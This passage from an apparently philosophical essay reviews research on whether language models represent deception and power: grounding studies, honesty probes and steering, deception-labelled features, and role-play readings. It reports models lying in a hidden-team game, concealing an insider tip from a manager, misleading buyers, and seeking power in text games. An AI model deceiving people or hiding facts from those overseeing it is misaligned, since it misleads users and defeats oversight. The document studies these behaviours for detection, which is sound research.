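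Four smaller models did no better than guessing on spatial terms and compass directions. GPT-3's top answer was usually wrong, but one of its top three was correct at least 60% of the time for both kinds of direction. The scoring for colours was generous, since "blue" counted as correct for "navy blue" even though "blue" was an example in the prompt. When Patel and Pavlick required the exact name, scores were lower but followed the same trends.

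GPT-3 had apparently learned from text how these words relate to one another. But the relations fitted the rotated worlds as well as the true one, which is Newman's objection on a small scale, so GPT-3 needed the examples to determine which way was north. The grids and colour codes in the examples were also text, so Harnad could object that they only connected words to more symbols. Patel and Pavlick acknowledge that their method is limited to concepts that someone can write out in this way, and nobody has done this for deception.

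### Ratings of 4,442 words

In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) covered a much wider range of concepts. They asked four models to rate 4,442 English words and compared the results with two large collections of human ratings.

Xu and colleagues used human ratings of words from two datasets. In the Glasgow Norms, 829 people rated words on seven features that don't directly concern the senses or movement, including how good or bad a word's meaning is, how exciting it is, how easy it is to imagine, and how much control the word makes the rater feel. In the Lancaster Norms, 3,500 people rated how much they experience what a word stands for through six senses (sight, hearing, touch, smell, taste and sensations inside the body) and through actions with five parts of the body (the leg, arm, torso, mouth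 and the rest of the head).

Xu and colleagues gave the models almost the same instructions as the people. But when asked how much they experienced a word by sensing or moving, the models kept answering that they had no body, so the researchers instead asked how much human beings experience it.

The models agreed closely with people on some non-sensory features. For how good or bad a word's meaning is, the correlation with people was 0.90 for GPT-3.5 and 0.93 for GPT-4, where 1 would mean that the model put the words in the same order as people did. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, gives lower correlations for sight (0.27 for GPT-3.5 and 0.76 for GPT-4) and for actions with the leg or foot (0.38 and 0.58).

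People also disagree with one another, so the researchers compared how well each model agreed with individual people to how well pairs of people agreed with each other. The table shows the number of features for which they found no evidence that the model did worse.

| Model | Trained on | Non-sensory (of 7) | Sensory (of 6) | Motor (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Text | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM 2 | Text | 2 | 0 | 0 |
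| GPT-4 | Text and images | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Gemini 1.0 | Text and images | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Both text-only models fell short of the human standard on every sensory and motor feature. Xu and colleagues suggest that the results on movement may be poor because people seldom describe movements in writing, or because concepts of movement depend more on having a body. Only the second explanation would imply a limit to what text could teach.

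Xu and colleagues also looked for an effect of training on images. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 most for the features most closely related to sight in people's ratings, including touch and ease of imagining. How closely a feature was related to sight accounted for about 70% of the variation in improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, and 26% from PaLM 2 to Gemini. This suggests that training on images helped, but the models in each pair also differ in other ways that their developers have not disclosed. Xu and colleagues also report that DeepSeek-V3, a text-only model, performed about as well as GPT-4, so images may not be the main reason for GPT-4's better results.

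### Later tests of ratings and free associations

Results from Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) make the ratings harder to interpret. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, they tested GPT-4o-mini, a small model that accepts images. Its ratings for sight had a correlation of −0.08 with people's, so accepting images had not given it a human-like sense of which words are visual. After they trained it further on people's ratings of about 2,400 English words, its correlations in a test on English words rose above 0.8 for seven of the eleven sensory and motor features, though taste reached only 0.56.

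Training the model on Dutch ratings of the senses improved its English ratings, even for movement, which the Dutch training had not covered. Training it on questions and answers about the senses improved its ratings much less and made no significant difference for five of the eleven features.

Wu and colleagues conclude that such training can steer a model towards more grounded representations. But the model received numbers and had no more contact with sights or smells than before. A system can therefore agree closely with people about what they sense without sensing those things itself. The model may also have known more about the senses before training than its low scores showed.

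In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) found that results depend on how researchers question the models. They tested 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, on abstract words. In one experiment, each model listed four properties, situations or associations for each of 293 nouns. Given "art", a person might mention a painting, a feeling of awe or a favourite concert. Another model sorted the answers into four categories: the senses and movement, emotions and inner states, social life, and verbal association.

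Models gave more verbal associations than people and mentioned emotions and inner states less. For each word, Chlapanis and colleagues compared how often people and models gave answers in each category. The best model's average correlation with people was about 0.37, compared with an estimated 0.97 or so between two groups of people. A second experiment, with other words and categories, gave 0.33 and 0.91. The models resembled one another more than people, and larger models were not reliably closer to people. When the researchers sorted three leading models' answers by hand, the correlations barely changed.

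The gap was much smaller when the same models rated 751 nouns directly on 14 features, including emotion, morality, thought and social life. The best model reached about 0.76, compared with an estimated 0.89 between people. So the models could often recognise that a word had to do with emotion or social life, but when they could answer freely, they didn't mention these things as people do.

This is a real difference between models and people, but it doesn't show that their words refer to different things. A judge and a swindler would probably list different features for "deception", but both would be talking about deception. The difference is better evidence that models lack, or at least don't use, some of the associations that come from experience.

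Images may not help much with abstract words. Chlapanis and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Pezzelle and co-workers, which found that training on images brought models closer to people for pairs of concrete words but made little difference for abstract ones. That study used much older models, but the three leading models in the 2026 experiments all accept images, and their free associations were still far from people's.

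### Where "deceive" and "power" fall in these ratings

Xu and colleagues use "justice" as their example of an abstract word and don't discuss the ratings of "deceive" or "power". Models do worst on sensory and motor features, but these probably matter little to either word, since deception has no taste and exercising political power doesn't require a particular part of the body.

The feature that sounds closest to power is dominance, the amount of control a word makes the rater feel. Dominance ratings from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 correlated with people's ratings at 0.62 and 0.63, and each model agreed with individual people better than people agreed with one another. But these ratings describe the rater's feelings, and "tyrant" might make someone feel powerless even though tyrants have a great deal of power.

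*Quantifying social semantics* comes closer to the subject, with people's ratings of how socially relevant 8,388 English words are. According to *Social semantics*, the definition the ratings used included social behaviour, roles, institutions and values. "Deceive" and "power" would presumably score highly. However, *The Influence of Social Word Features on Early Word Learning* points out that these ratings don't distinguish agency and intention from other parts of social life, such as cooperation. A model could rate "deceive" as highly social and still wrongly apply it to an honest minister who relied on a withdrawn report.

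"Power" is also ambiguous, and a rating of the word alone doesn't show which meaning the rater had in mind. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* addresses this problem for the senses and movement by using ratings of ambiguous words in context. Even when the meaning is clear, though, a rating places a word on a scale and doesn't test whether someone can tell who deceived whom.

### Beliefs, aims and lies as causes of text

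Text may teach more about agents than about colours because agents write it. A zebra affects a page only if somebody notices it and chooses to write about it, whereas the writer's beliefs and aims affect every page.

Andreas (2022) argues in *Language Models as Agent Models* that, to predict the next word, a model can infer what sort of agent probably wrote the text so far, including that agent's beliefs and goals. Those inferred beliefs and goals can then influence what the model writes, much as a person's intentions influence what they say. He calls this a model of intentional communication only in a "specific, narrow sense", and he cites findings that even the unreliable models of the time did this to some extent.

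Suppose one seller in ten lies about how long a generator has run. When a buyer asks for the service records, 60% of the liars change the subject, but only 10% of the honest sellers do. Among 100 sellers, six liars and nine honest sellers will change the subject, so the chance that a seller who does so is lying is 6 in 15, or 40%. A model that raises its estimate from 10% to 40% can better predict the rest of the correspondence, which may include a complaint about the meter.

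But a model could make the same prediction by learning that complaints often follow a change of subject, without representing anyone as a liar. Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument from prediction suggests that tracking the seller's beliefs would help more when the model has to predict many texts about him, such as his messages to the buyer and to his partner.

Training text also contains actual lies, whereas it contains only descriptions of zebras. If a seller writes that a generator has run for 200 hours when he knows it has run for 9,000, his message is part of the deception. An archive that holds this message may also hold the seller's note to his partner giving the true figure, and the buyer's reply accepting the price because the machine is nearly new. These texts record what the seller knew, what he said and what the buyer believed as a result, which are the main elements in Ward and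 colleagues' definition of deception. The causal chain from real deceptions to the model's word "deceive" can therefore be shorter than the chain from zebras to "zebra". A lie between characters in a novel is different, because the author isn't trying to deceive anyone.

People also exercise power in writing. A letter of dismissal removes an official from office, and a court order changes what somebody is allowed to do. The letter isn't itself the power, since the same words from a stranger would have no effect. But Reid thought people know power through its exertions, and sending the letter is an exertion of power.

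### A lie on the page is not marked as one

A critic can reply that a model learns little from lies if it can't tell which statements are lies. An honest seller might write the same message about a generator that has run for 200 hours, and training rewards the model in the same way for predicting either message. Andreas himself says that models get "no direct evidence" of the inner states of the people who wrote their training text.

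This weakens the argument, but the lies people hear aren't marked as lies either. People mostly learn about them from later evidence, and confessions, retractions and court judgments also appear in text. If the seller's note to his partner is in the same file as his message to the buyer, a model can compare the two. This is harder if a newspaper exposes the lie years later, because the model then has to connect two documents that may have appeared at different points in its training.

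Exposed lies are also an unrepresentative sample. They are mostly lies that failed and that somebody thought worth investigating, so a reader who relied on them could easily conclude that liars usually get caught. Training text also contains false accusations of lying.

The marked cases may still help a model interpret the unmarked ones. GPT-3 could use a few labelled directions to name others because it had already learned how the words relate. A model might likewise find that some sellers avoid certain questions and change their figures, and then learn from a few exposed frauds to call this behaviour deception. Patel and Pavlick's experiment doesn't test this conjecture. The pattern might also be too broad, covering everyone who answers evasively, including honest sellers embarrassed about their poor records.

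So the presence of lies in training text doesn't show how much a model learns from them.

### Learning about power without acting

Power is harder to learn from records because it concerns what an agent can bring about. Suppose a minister has backed twenty budgets and nineteen of them passed. His support may have got them through, or he may choose budgets that are likely to pass anyway. The record fits both explanations, but backing a budget that everyone expects to fail could help show which is right. A model that only predicts text is a passive learner, so it can't arrange such a test during training.

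Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, argue that a passive learner can still learn how to carry out experiments that test cause and effect. Records of other agents' experiments show which events tend to occur together, and also how an agent changes one thing, watches what follows and uses the result. A system that has learned this strategy from records could apply it when it first gets the chance to act. Lampinen and colleagues report that passive learning can produce such strategies in various settings, particularly when explanations accompany the examples.

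Explanations matter for language models because people often write down why they tried something and what they learned from the result. An engineer may explain that she replaced only the fuse to find out whether it was at fault. An inquiry may conclude that a minister had the power to close a bridge, because the bridge stayed open for weeks after inspectors asked for its closure, until he signed the order.

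Lampinen and colleagues made simplifying assumptions to get this result, and they leave open whether passive learning would work in practice without them. They also stress that active learning can be much more effective for people, animals and artificial agents. They expect models that are further trained by acting to develop more robust strategies than purely passive learners. Many developers now train models this way.

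A model that acts can learn some of what it can cause by trying things, so it doesn't depend entirely on accounts of other agents' power. This partly meets Reid's demand that the idea of active power come from one's own exertion. But Reid and Locke meant conscious exertion, and an agent can successfully test what its actions cause without being conscious of exerting itself.

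## Whether models represent deception and power, or only the words

A model that predicts a lying seller's next message might track what the seller knows, or it might only have learned that complaints tend to follow a change of subject. Its text could be the same either way, so researchers have looked inside models for something like D, the imagined pattern of activity that appears when one person deceives another.

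A state that represents deception should respond to deception on any topic and in any wording, but not to mere falsehood or to the word "deception". Altering that state should also change what the model does.

### Finding a direction

As a model processes a text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. The simplest way to look for deception is to record the activations for many deceptive texts and many honest ones, average each group, and subtract one average from the other:

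*v* = (average of *h* over deceptive texts) − (average of *h* over honest texts)

Here *h* is the activations in one layer, and *v* is the direction from the honest average to the deceptive one. Researchers can use *v* as a probe, a simple classifier that reads a property off the activations. The probe's score for a new text is (*h* · *v*) / |*v*|, where *h* · *v* means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results, and |*v*| is the length of *v*. Researchers can also use *v* to steer the model, by replacing *h* with *h* + *λv* while it writes. A positive *λ* should make the model more deceptive and a negative *λ* more honest.

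Suppose a layer had only two numbers. If honest texts average (1, 2) and deceptive texts average (4, 6), then *v* is (3, 4), with length 5. The honest average scores (1 × 3 + 2 × 4) / 5 = 2.2 and the deceptive average scores 7.2, so a sensible cut-off is the midpoint, 4.7. A new text at (3, 5) scores 5.8, so the probe classifies it as deceptive. To steer a model whose activations are (1, 1), researchers could add *v* once, which changes the activations to (4, 5) and raises the score from 1.4 to 6.4.

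The subtraction keeps every difference between the two groups of texts, whether or not it concerns deception. If the deceptive texts all came from people selling generators and the honest ones from weather reports, *v* would mostly separate sales talk from weather. What *v* captures therefore depends on which texts the researchers compare.

### Models told to lie

The easiest way to get matching texts is to tell a model to be honest in one case and dishonest in the other. *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) did this with a set of true statements. It used a variant of the method that finds the main pattern in the differences between paired activations. The resulting direction distinguished new honest examples from dishonest ones more than 90% of the time.

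They then tested the direction on a model that had a reason to lie but no instruction to. The prompt described a student who got a D− and secretly threw out the teacher's gradebook, so the teacher had to ask everyone for their grades. The detector responded when the model wrote that it would claim a B+. It also responded to "too high that it would raise suspicion", where the model was discussing a lie rather than telling one. And it responded to hallucinations, which are falsehoods a model produces without any apparent aim of misleading anyone. So the direction carried over to a new situation but did not distinguish deception from talk about lying or from mere falsehood.

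Steering worked in their demonstrations. Adding the honesty direction got a lying model to name Mount Everest as the highest mountain, and subtracting it got an honest model to say that the highest mountain was in the United States.

Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Lie?*, tried to separate lies from hallucinations. They used a direction built from 200 pairs of prompts to steer Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta. When told to lie, the model still answered honestly 20% of the time. Steering it towards honesty raised this to 60%, and steering it away from honesty reduced it to zero. Separately, they switched off 12 of the model's 1,024 attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. This reduced lying to roughly the model's hallucination rate.

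The activations for true answers, hallucinations and lies also formed separate groups, with the hallucinations closer to the true answers than the lies were. This separation might reflect a state that distinguishes lying from being wrong, or it might reflect the prompt, since all the lies came with a dishonest instruction and the hallucinations did not. It is also a problem to call these answers deceptive, because someone who asks for a lie about the capital of Australia and is told "Sydney" has not been deceived.

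A third experiment by Huan and colleagues is better evidence, because the lies in it served a purpose. A model played a salesperson, and another program played the buyer. The salesperson's prompt gave it a reason to mislead the buyer about the product's limitations. Steering made the salesperson more honest with a smaller loss of sales than rewriting its prompt did. The steering direction, which was derived from lies told on request, therefore had some influence on lies told to make a sale.

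### Models with a reason to lie

*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compared instructed and spontaneous deception in a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Every prompt stated a fact and asked a question about it. Some prompts told the model to be honest or to deceive. Others only described a situation in which deceiving would be advantageous, and another model then judged whether the answer was honest. Luikham trained a probe on each kind of deception and tested each probe on both. The table gives the average of each probe's accuracy on honest and on deceptive answers.

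| Trained on | Tested on instructed deception | Tested on spontaneous deception |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed deception | 100% | 89% |
| Spontaneous deception | 98% | 93% |

The directions for instructed and spontaneous deception were partly aligned. Their cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.52 for fabrications and 0.44 for omissions, against about 0.01 by chance. So being told to deceive and having a reason to deceive have partly similar effects inside this model, but the effects also differ a lot. When a probe trained on instructed deception also had to tell fabrications from omissions, it recognised only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of omissions.

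The direction from instructed deception also steered answers to the prompts without instructions. When Luikham added it, the average fabrication score of those answers rose from about 6 to 85 on a scale from 0 to 100. Subtracting it turned 97% of the fabricated answers honest, compared with 35% for random directions of the same size. Even a random change can therefore disrupt a lie, but the difference is large, even though few scenarios produced fabrications.

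The directions that steered the model best came from the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. A probe at that token could barely detect spontaneous deception, with an accuracy of 53%, while detection worked much better on the tokens of the answer. The directions that best changed the model's behaviour were therefore not the ones that best detected deception, and evidence about one kind isn't necessarily evidence about the other.

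The gap was wider in a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. *Rift* (2026) reports a direction that separated lies from honest answers well, with an AUC of 0.93. AUC is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen lie above a randomly chosen honest answer, so guessing gives 0.5. Adding the direction did not make the model lie coherently, and subtracting it from a lying model did not restore the truth in any of eight attempts. By the third test, this direction is a sign of lying that the model doesn't seem to use. The result may reflect the limits of small models more than the way models represent deception, since this model was also poor at producing lies.

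Other results suggest that there may be no single direction for deception. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, found that using a single probe for all kinds of deception raised the AUC by only 0.032, whereas choosing the best probe for each kind after the fact raised it by 0.108. They conclude that pairs of honest and dishonest instructions capture the intent to deceive rather than the content of particular lies. That would count in favour of such directions on the second test, because intent separates a lie from a mistake. However, the choice of prompt accounted for about 71% of the variation in probe performance, and a state that tracked intent should not depend so heavily on how researchers phrase the instruction.

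*Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) reports that removing one direction after another from the activations erases some of the information about deception, but not all of it. This suggests that the model spreads this information over many directions.

### Lies and honest answers in the same words

A probe could pass many of these experiments by detecting how liars phrase things rather than lying itself. The clearest way to rule this out is to compare a lie and an honest answer that are worded identically.

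*The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) includes lies and honest answers with the same wording. Models often deny knowing the answer to a dangerous question, for example about biological weapons, even when other tests show that they know it. When they don't know an answer, the same models honestly say "I do not know the answer." The paper has 78 lies and 112 honest answers from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct that use this exact sentence.

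The researchers first tested role-play directions, computed by subtracting a model's average activations in honest roles from those in deceptive ones. These transferred fairly well across different sets of lies. One was meant to detect people hiding what they know, but it flagged nearly every reply that said "I do not know", whether true or false. When true and false replies had identical wording, the three main role-play directions did no better than random directions might on Llama and Qwen, and reached only the edge of the random range on Gemma. On Mistral, one of the three did better. So for this kind of lie, the directions mostly tracked the words.

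Al Zami and colleagues then tried a direction that had nothing to do with lying. They used 60 questions that the model could certainly answer and 60 about unrecorded details of real places, which nobody could answer. They inserted the same denial of knowledge in the model's reply to every question, then subtracted the average activations for the unanswerable questions from those for the answerable ones. The resulting direction separated lies from identically worded honest denials in two models and narrowly in a third, but not in the fourth.

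This is among the best evidence that something in a model tracks more than wording, because the two replies were identical. But the questions differed, and a simple text classifier could tell apart the two sets used to build the direction 95% of the time, so the direction may partly reflect what kind of question the model faces. In either case, it seems to track whether the model knows the answer. That is only one part of a lie, since the same state would presumably also be present when the model knows the answer and gives it.

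### Features labelled "deception"

Researchers also search for concepts without choosing examples in advance. They train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to break a model's activations into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at a time. A language model then gives each feature a label, such as "deception and betrayal". If these labels were right, researchers could detect deception by checking whether the deception features were active.

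In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested this with a game adapted from *Secret Hitler*, in which players belong to hidden teams. Each model received the record of a game in progress in which it secretly led one side. The other players demanded to know its side, and telling the truth would probably lose it the game. All 38 models lied at least once, though some played only a couple of times.

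Most of the features labelled as deception, including "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation", stayed inactive during the lies, though one labelled as secrecy in interactions responded reliably. The researchers also turned more than a hundred deception-related features up or down in Llama 3.3 70B, and none of these changes stopped it from lying about its team. In one version of the game, it kept claiming to be a Snail when it was the leader of the Slugs. The same tool could stop the model from mentioning bananas by turning down a feature labelled as bananas.

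A likely explanation is that the features respond to text about deception. "I am a Snail" is not about deception, whereas a novel about an unfaithful husband is. If so, these features would fail the tests for representing deception in much the same way as a state that represents only the word. DeLeeuw and colleagues call their results preliminary, and the labels may have been wrong.

They had more success in a stock-trading scenario when they did not rely on feature labels. Patterns of feature activity separated the cases in which a model traded on inside information from those in which it refused. But this compares trading with refusing, rather than lying with honesty. The features that differed most had labels such as "Financial trading transactions", as one would expect if the model was representing the trade.

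### Which outputs count as deception

In all of these experiments, someone has to decide which answers are deceptive. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack examples they can label with confidence, at least for strategic deception, in which a system tries to cause a false belief to achieve something.

It can be hard to tell strategy from reflex. A dog may whine at the door as if it needed the toilet and then run off to play. It might be trying to mislead its owner, or it might only have learned that whining opens the door. We could learn more by seeing whether it gives up when the owner is plainly sceptical. Similarly, a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may do so without representing what Alice will believe.

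Role-play also makes it hard to tell whether a model is being deceptive. In one prompt from a test called MASK, the model plays a Secret Service agent who guards a secure facility under the White House and has a reason to hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with a short piece of fiction that described the agent's rigid posture. The answer was dishonest under the test's rules, but a novelist who writes a lying character isn't deceiving the reader. When Smith and colleagues asked the model who would most likely write such prompts, it often suggested an AI safety researcher.

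A prompt can also change what a model believes, if models believe anything. When Gemini was told that it was Qwen, another company's model, it kept saying so under most questioning. Smith and colleagues think this may be better described as a changed belief than as a lie. A model is therefore not always being deceptive when its answer contradicts what it says elsewhere.

If the labels are wrong, the direction that researchers calculate from them will be wrong too. For example, a probe trained on role-played deception might detect fiction instead of deception.

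Tests of behaviour face the same difficulty. In a 2024 study, Thilo Hagendorff gave models short scenarios in which reaching a goal required misleading somebody. In one, a burglar asks where something valuable is. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, report that larger models such as GPT-4 could carry out deceptive strategies in these tasks. In the burglar scenario, they had to work out which answer would give the burglar a false belief.

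Such reasoning can be fragile. In a 2023 experiment by Tomer Ullman, a character finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". GPT-3.5 correctly answered that she would expect chocolate, but it often made mistakes when the bag was transparent and she could see the popcorn. Pi and colleagues later found that many of these errors went away when the prompt stated that a transparent bag shows its contents. The older models may therefore have been better at tracking beliefs than at working out what people can see.

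### Four ways to mistake an output for deception

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) points out that Hagendorff's prompts told the models who knew what and gave them a goal that required deception. The results show that models can choose a misleading action, but not that they had a deceptive aim of their own. The preprint describes four mistakes of this general sort and tests for them in Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B.

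In a guessing game, models made the mistake that Shkolnikov calls deferred commitment. The prompt listed ten options and told the model to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". When asked later, the models named options across the list, and the answer could change from one question to the next. The text up to "DONE" was identical in every run, so the model was in the same state each time and could not have made a different secret choice in each. The changing answers therefore did not show that it was cheating, as they would seem to in a person. When the prompt stated that the secret choice was number 8, the models assigned that option about 99.9% of the probability, so they could keep to a choice that was already in the text.

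Selection misattribution is the mistake of assuming that a model preferred whatever it wrote. Because the choice of each token is partly random, a model can give a false answer even if it ranked the true one higher. Shkolnikov showed models a log with seven warnings and asked whether it contained more than five. Under settings that made a false answer possible, about one in five answers was false. A random selector outside the model, which no one would say was lying, produced false answers about half the time.

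A model may really prefer a false answer for reasons that have nothing to do with misleading anyone, and Shkolnikov calls overlooking this "utility misattribution." In the stock-trading experiments, which address this problem, a model plays Alpha, a trading system that receives a secret tip about a merger and trades on it. The model must then say whether it received non-public information before the announcement. Amy, the manager who reads the report, knows nothing about where the trade came from in one version and has already seen the tip in the other. Neither version has financial stakes.

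If a model is sensitive to whether its answer can mislead, it should prefer denying the tip more strongly when Amy doesn't know about it. Both models did, and the table shows the increase in percentage points.

| Wording of the question | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 59 | 25 |
| Negative | 8 | 1 |
| Average | 33 | 13 |

This result bears more directly on deception than any detector of false statements, because a denial can give Amy a false belief only if she doesn't already know the truth. An honest mistake would not depend on what she knows. But the size of the effect varied greatly with the wording of the question. The version in which Amy knows also repeats that the merger was "communicated to you before it was public", which might make "Yes" more likely regardless of who knew about it. A follow-up experiment on how to word Amy's belief was inconclusive. A version in which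 someone other than Amy has seen the tip would help, because the prompt would repeat the same fact but Amy could still be deceived.

Telling Alpha to maximise its returns also increased concealment, even when concealing the tip would lose money. The instruction seems to have prompted the model to act like a dishonest trader more than to calculate what dishonesty would earn. Shkolnikov treats this comparison as exploratory because the models did not reliably register the payoffs.

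The last mistake, emergence misattribution, is about where a deceptive strategy comes from. Giving the models a goal and a motive for concealment had much less effect than also telling them to pass the trade off as the result of public analysis. The added instruction raised the preference for concealment by a further 48 points in Gemma and 24 in Qwen. Any strategy that the prompt did not supply could have come from training text, which contains many examples of concealment. But people also learn most of their ways of deceiving from others, and someone who lies on orders still knows what a lie is. The source of a strategy therefore matters less for whether a model represents deception than for whether it has aims of its own.

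### Whether one state passes all the tests

None of the directions in these experiments passes all three tests. Luikham's come closest to passing the first and third, because they carry over between instructed and spontaneous deception and change what the model writes. But those experiments did not compare lies with honest answers in the same words. The direction that does best in that comparison tracks knowledge and doesn't by itself distinguish a liar from someone who gives a correct answer.

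The results count against the view that models represent only the words. If they did, nothing in them should have distinguished a false "I do not know the answer." from a true one, and what Amy knew should have made no difference beyond the wording of the prompt. The results fit better with a model that tracks some elements of deception separately: what it knows, what it is saying and, less certainly, what the listener knows. Rhee's account led us to expect this, and Ward and colleagues' definition combines similar elements. The experiments haven't shown that the model combines these elements into a state that represents deception as such.

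A language model may be able to deceive without having a concept of deception. Smith and colleagues give the example of a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another. The program may find each of these moves by searching through possible continuations, without any internal state that represents "discovered attack". A language model could likewise work out each misleading answer from scratch.

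Most of the directions come from a model's own lies, while the features labelled "deception" probably respond to stories about other people's lies. The human concept covers both, since someone who has it can recognise that the minister deceived the committee just as they once deceived their mother. Researchers could test whether a direction taken from a model's own lies also responds when the model reads about the minister's deception in a report that never uses a word for lying. If it did, but didn't respond to the minister who unknowingly relied on a withdrawn report, that would be much stronger evidence than we have now that the model represents deception. Teleosemantics would still require evidence about why training preserved that internal state.

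### Power

There is less evidence about power, and the main results come from Zou and colleagues. They used scenarios that people had ranked by how much power each involved, and looked for a direction for each of ten kinds of power, including coercive, economic, political and expert power. They also changed the behaviour of two chat models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, by training small additions that pushed the activations towards or away from power-seeking and immorality. The models then played 30 text-based games that score how much power a player gains.

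| Model | Pushed towards power | Unchanged | Pushed away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 108.0 | 106.2 | 100.0 |
| 13 billion parameters | 105.5 | 105.4 | 99.9 |

Pushing the models away from power had a modest effect, and pushing them towards it had almost none in the larger model. The researchers also targeted immorality, and the smaller model's immorality score moved more than its power score, so the game results don't isolate the effect of targeting power. A model that had become more polite in general might also seek less power.

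It is also unclear whether the detectors respond to power itself. Zou and colleagues found that their detector for immorality activated on the words "use the gun" even in harmless text, and they suggest that it may not reliably track intent. The detector for power could similarly activate on words such as "command" and "throne" even in text that isn't about power.

The same gap between doing and describing appears here. Zou and colleagues found that directions from the ranked scenarios were useful for monitoring how a model judges power in a situation, but a different procedure worked better for monitoring its own inclination to seek power. Only the judging bears directly on the word "power" in a sentence about a minister, because a person can know how much power a minister has without wanting power.

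A test of that knowledge could also use identical wording. Suppose a minister signs an order to close a bridge. In one version of the story he is still in office, and in the other the prime minister dismissed him an hour earlier. The order contains the same words in both versions, but it can close the bridge only if he is still in office. A state in the model that represents power should differ between the two versions as the model reads the order, and altering that state should change whether the model expects the bridge to close. The state should also respond to a gang leader whom every shopkeeper obeys, even if nobody calls him powerful. Comparing the directions for the ten kinds of power would help too. If they had little in common, that would suggest that the model's "power", like ours, may stand for several things.

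## Whether a model's words about its own conduct refer to it

Language models now send messages, run programs and negotiate, as well as write about what people have done. In experiments, they have misled the other party. Suppose a dealer uses a model to sell second-hand generators. The model receives records showing that one generator has run for 9,000 hours, but tells a buyer it has run for 200. After paying, the buyer reads the meter and complains, and the model writes, "I deceived you."

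If that sentence is true, this model has met deception firsthand, as the octopus did when it posed as B.

The sentence can be read in three ways. "I" may refer to the model, and "deceived" to what it did to the buyer. The model may instead be playing a dealer, in which case the sentence is about the character's act, as an actor's "I have done the deed" is about Macbeth's. Or the sentence may be a learned phrase that refers to nothing the model did. Confessions often follow complaints in training text, and the model may have written one for that reason alone.

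### Playing a deceiver

The role-play reading comes from *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023). Developers can make a chatbot by putting a description of a helpful assistant and some sample dialogue before the conversation. The model, which has learned to continue text, then writes what such an assistant would write. If the conversation turns into a story about a rejected lover, it writes what a rejected lover would. Shanahan and colleagues hold that the model has no beliefs or aims of its own, so it is "role-play all the way down". On their account, a chatbot cannot literally deceive anyone, but it can play a character who does.

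They suggest distinguishing a deceptive character from other sources of falsehood by asking the same question many times. A model that is making things up gives widely varying answers. A model whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup will keep naming France as champions, as an honest person would have done in 2018. A deceptive character may also give one listener consistent answers, but it has to adapt them to what each listener knows. In their example, one buyer knows a car's mileage but not its age, and another knows the reverse. A dishonest dealer can be expected to lie to each buyer about the fact that buyer doesn't know, so someone who plays both buyers can expose the lies.

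This test would expose a human dealer in the same way, so it cannot show whether the deception is the character's or the model's. The role-play reading depends instead on the claim that models have no beliefs or intentions, and Goldstein and Levinstein treat that question as much more open.

This reading also has trouble explaining who deceived the buyer. When Iago lies on stage, his victim is Othello, another character, but the man who bought the generator is a real person who lost real money. If a fraudster plays a bank manager and empties a customer's account, people say that the fraudster deceived the customer, not the imaginary manager. Shanahan and colleagues could answer that the fraudster has intentions of his own, whereas the model has none. But then either the dealer deceived the buyer or nobody did. Blaming the dealer is plausible if he told the model to lie, and less so if he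 only told it to sell. Shanahan and colleagues concede that the distinction between playing an agent and being one "starts to look a little moot" once role play affects the world.

Their account is also mainly about base models, which have learned only to predict text. They say it is unclear how well the account applies to models that have gone through reinforcement learning, as most chatbots now do.

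### What "I" picks out

"I" normally refers to whoever is speaking or writing, and it doesn't require self-awareness. A label on a vending machine that reads "I'm out of order" is about that machine, and becomes false when somebody repairs it. But a person chose those words and put them on a particular machine, whereas a chatbot's "I" could refer to the trained network, the service that runs all its conversations, or only the present conversation. In "I deceived you", "I" seems best read as the present conversation, since the same network may be dealing honestly with thousands of other users.

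In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters with 171 different emotions, and calculated a direction in its activations for each emotion. Using dialogues, they then found one set of directions for the emotions of whoever is speaking and a nearly unrelated set for those of the other speaker. The directions hardly changed when the speakers were "Person 1" and "Person 2" instead of a human and an assistant. The researchers found no directions reserved for the assistant's emotions, though they couldn't rule them out.

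This fits the role-play reading, because the model seems to represent the assistant as it represents any other character. It also fits the literal reading, because the English word "I" likewise refers to whoever is speaking, and people don't need a private word to refer to themselves.

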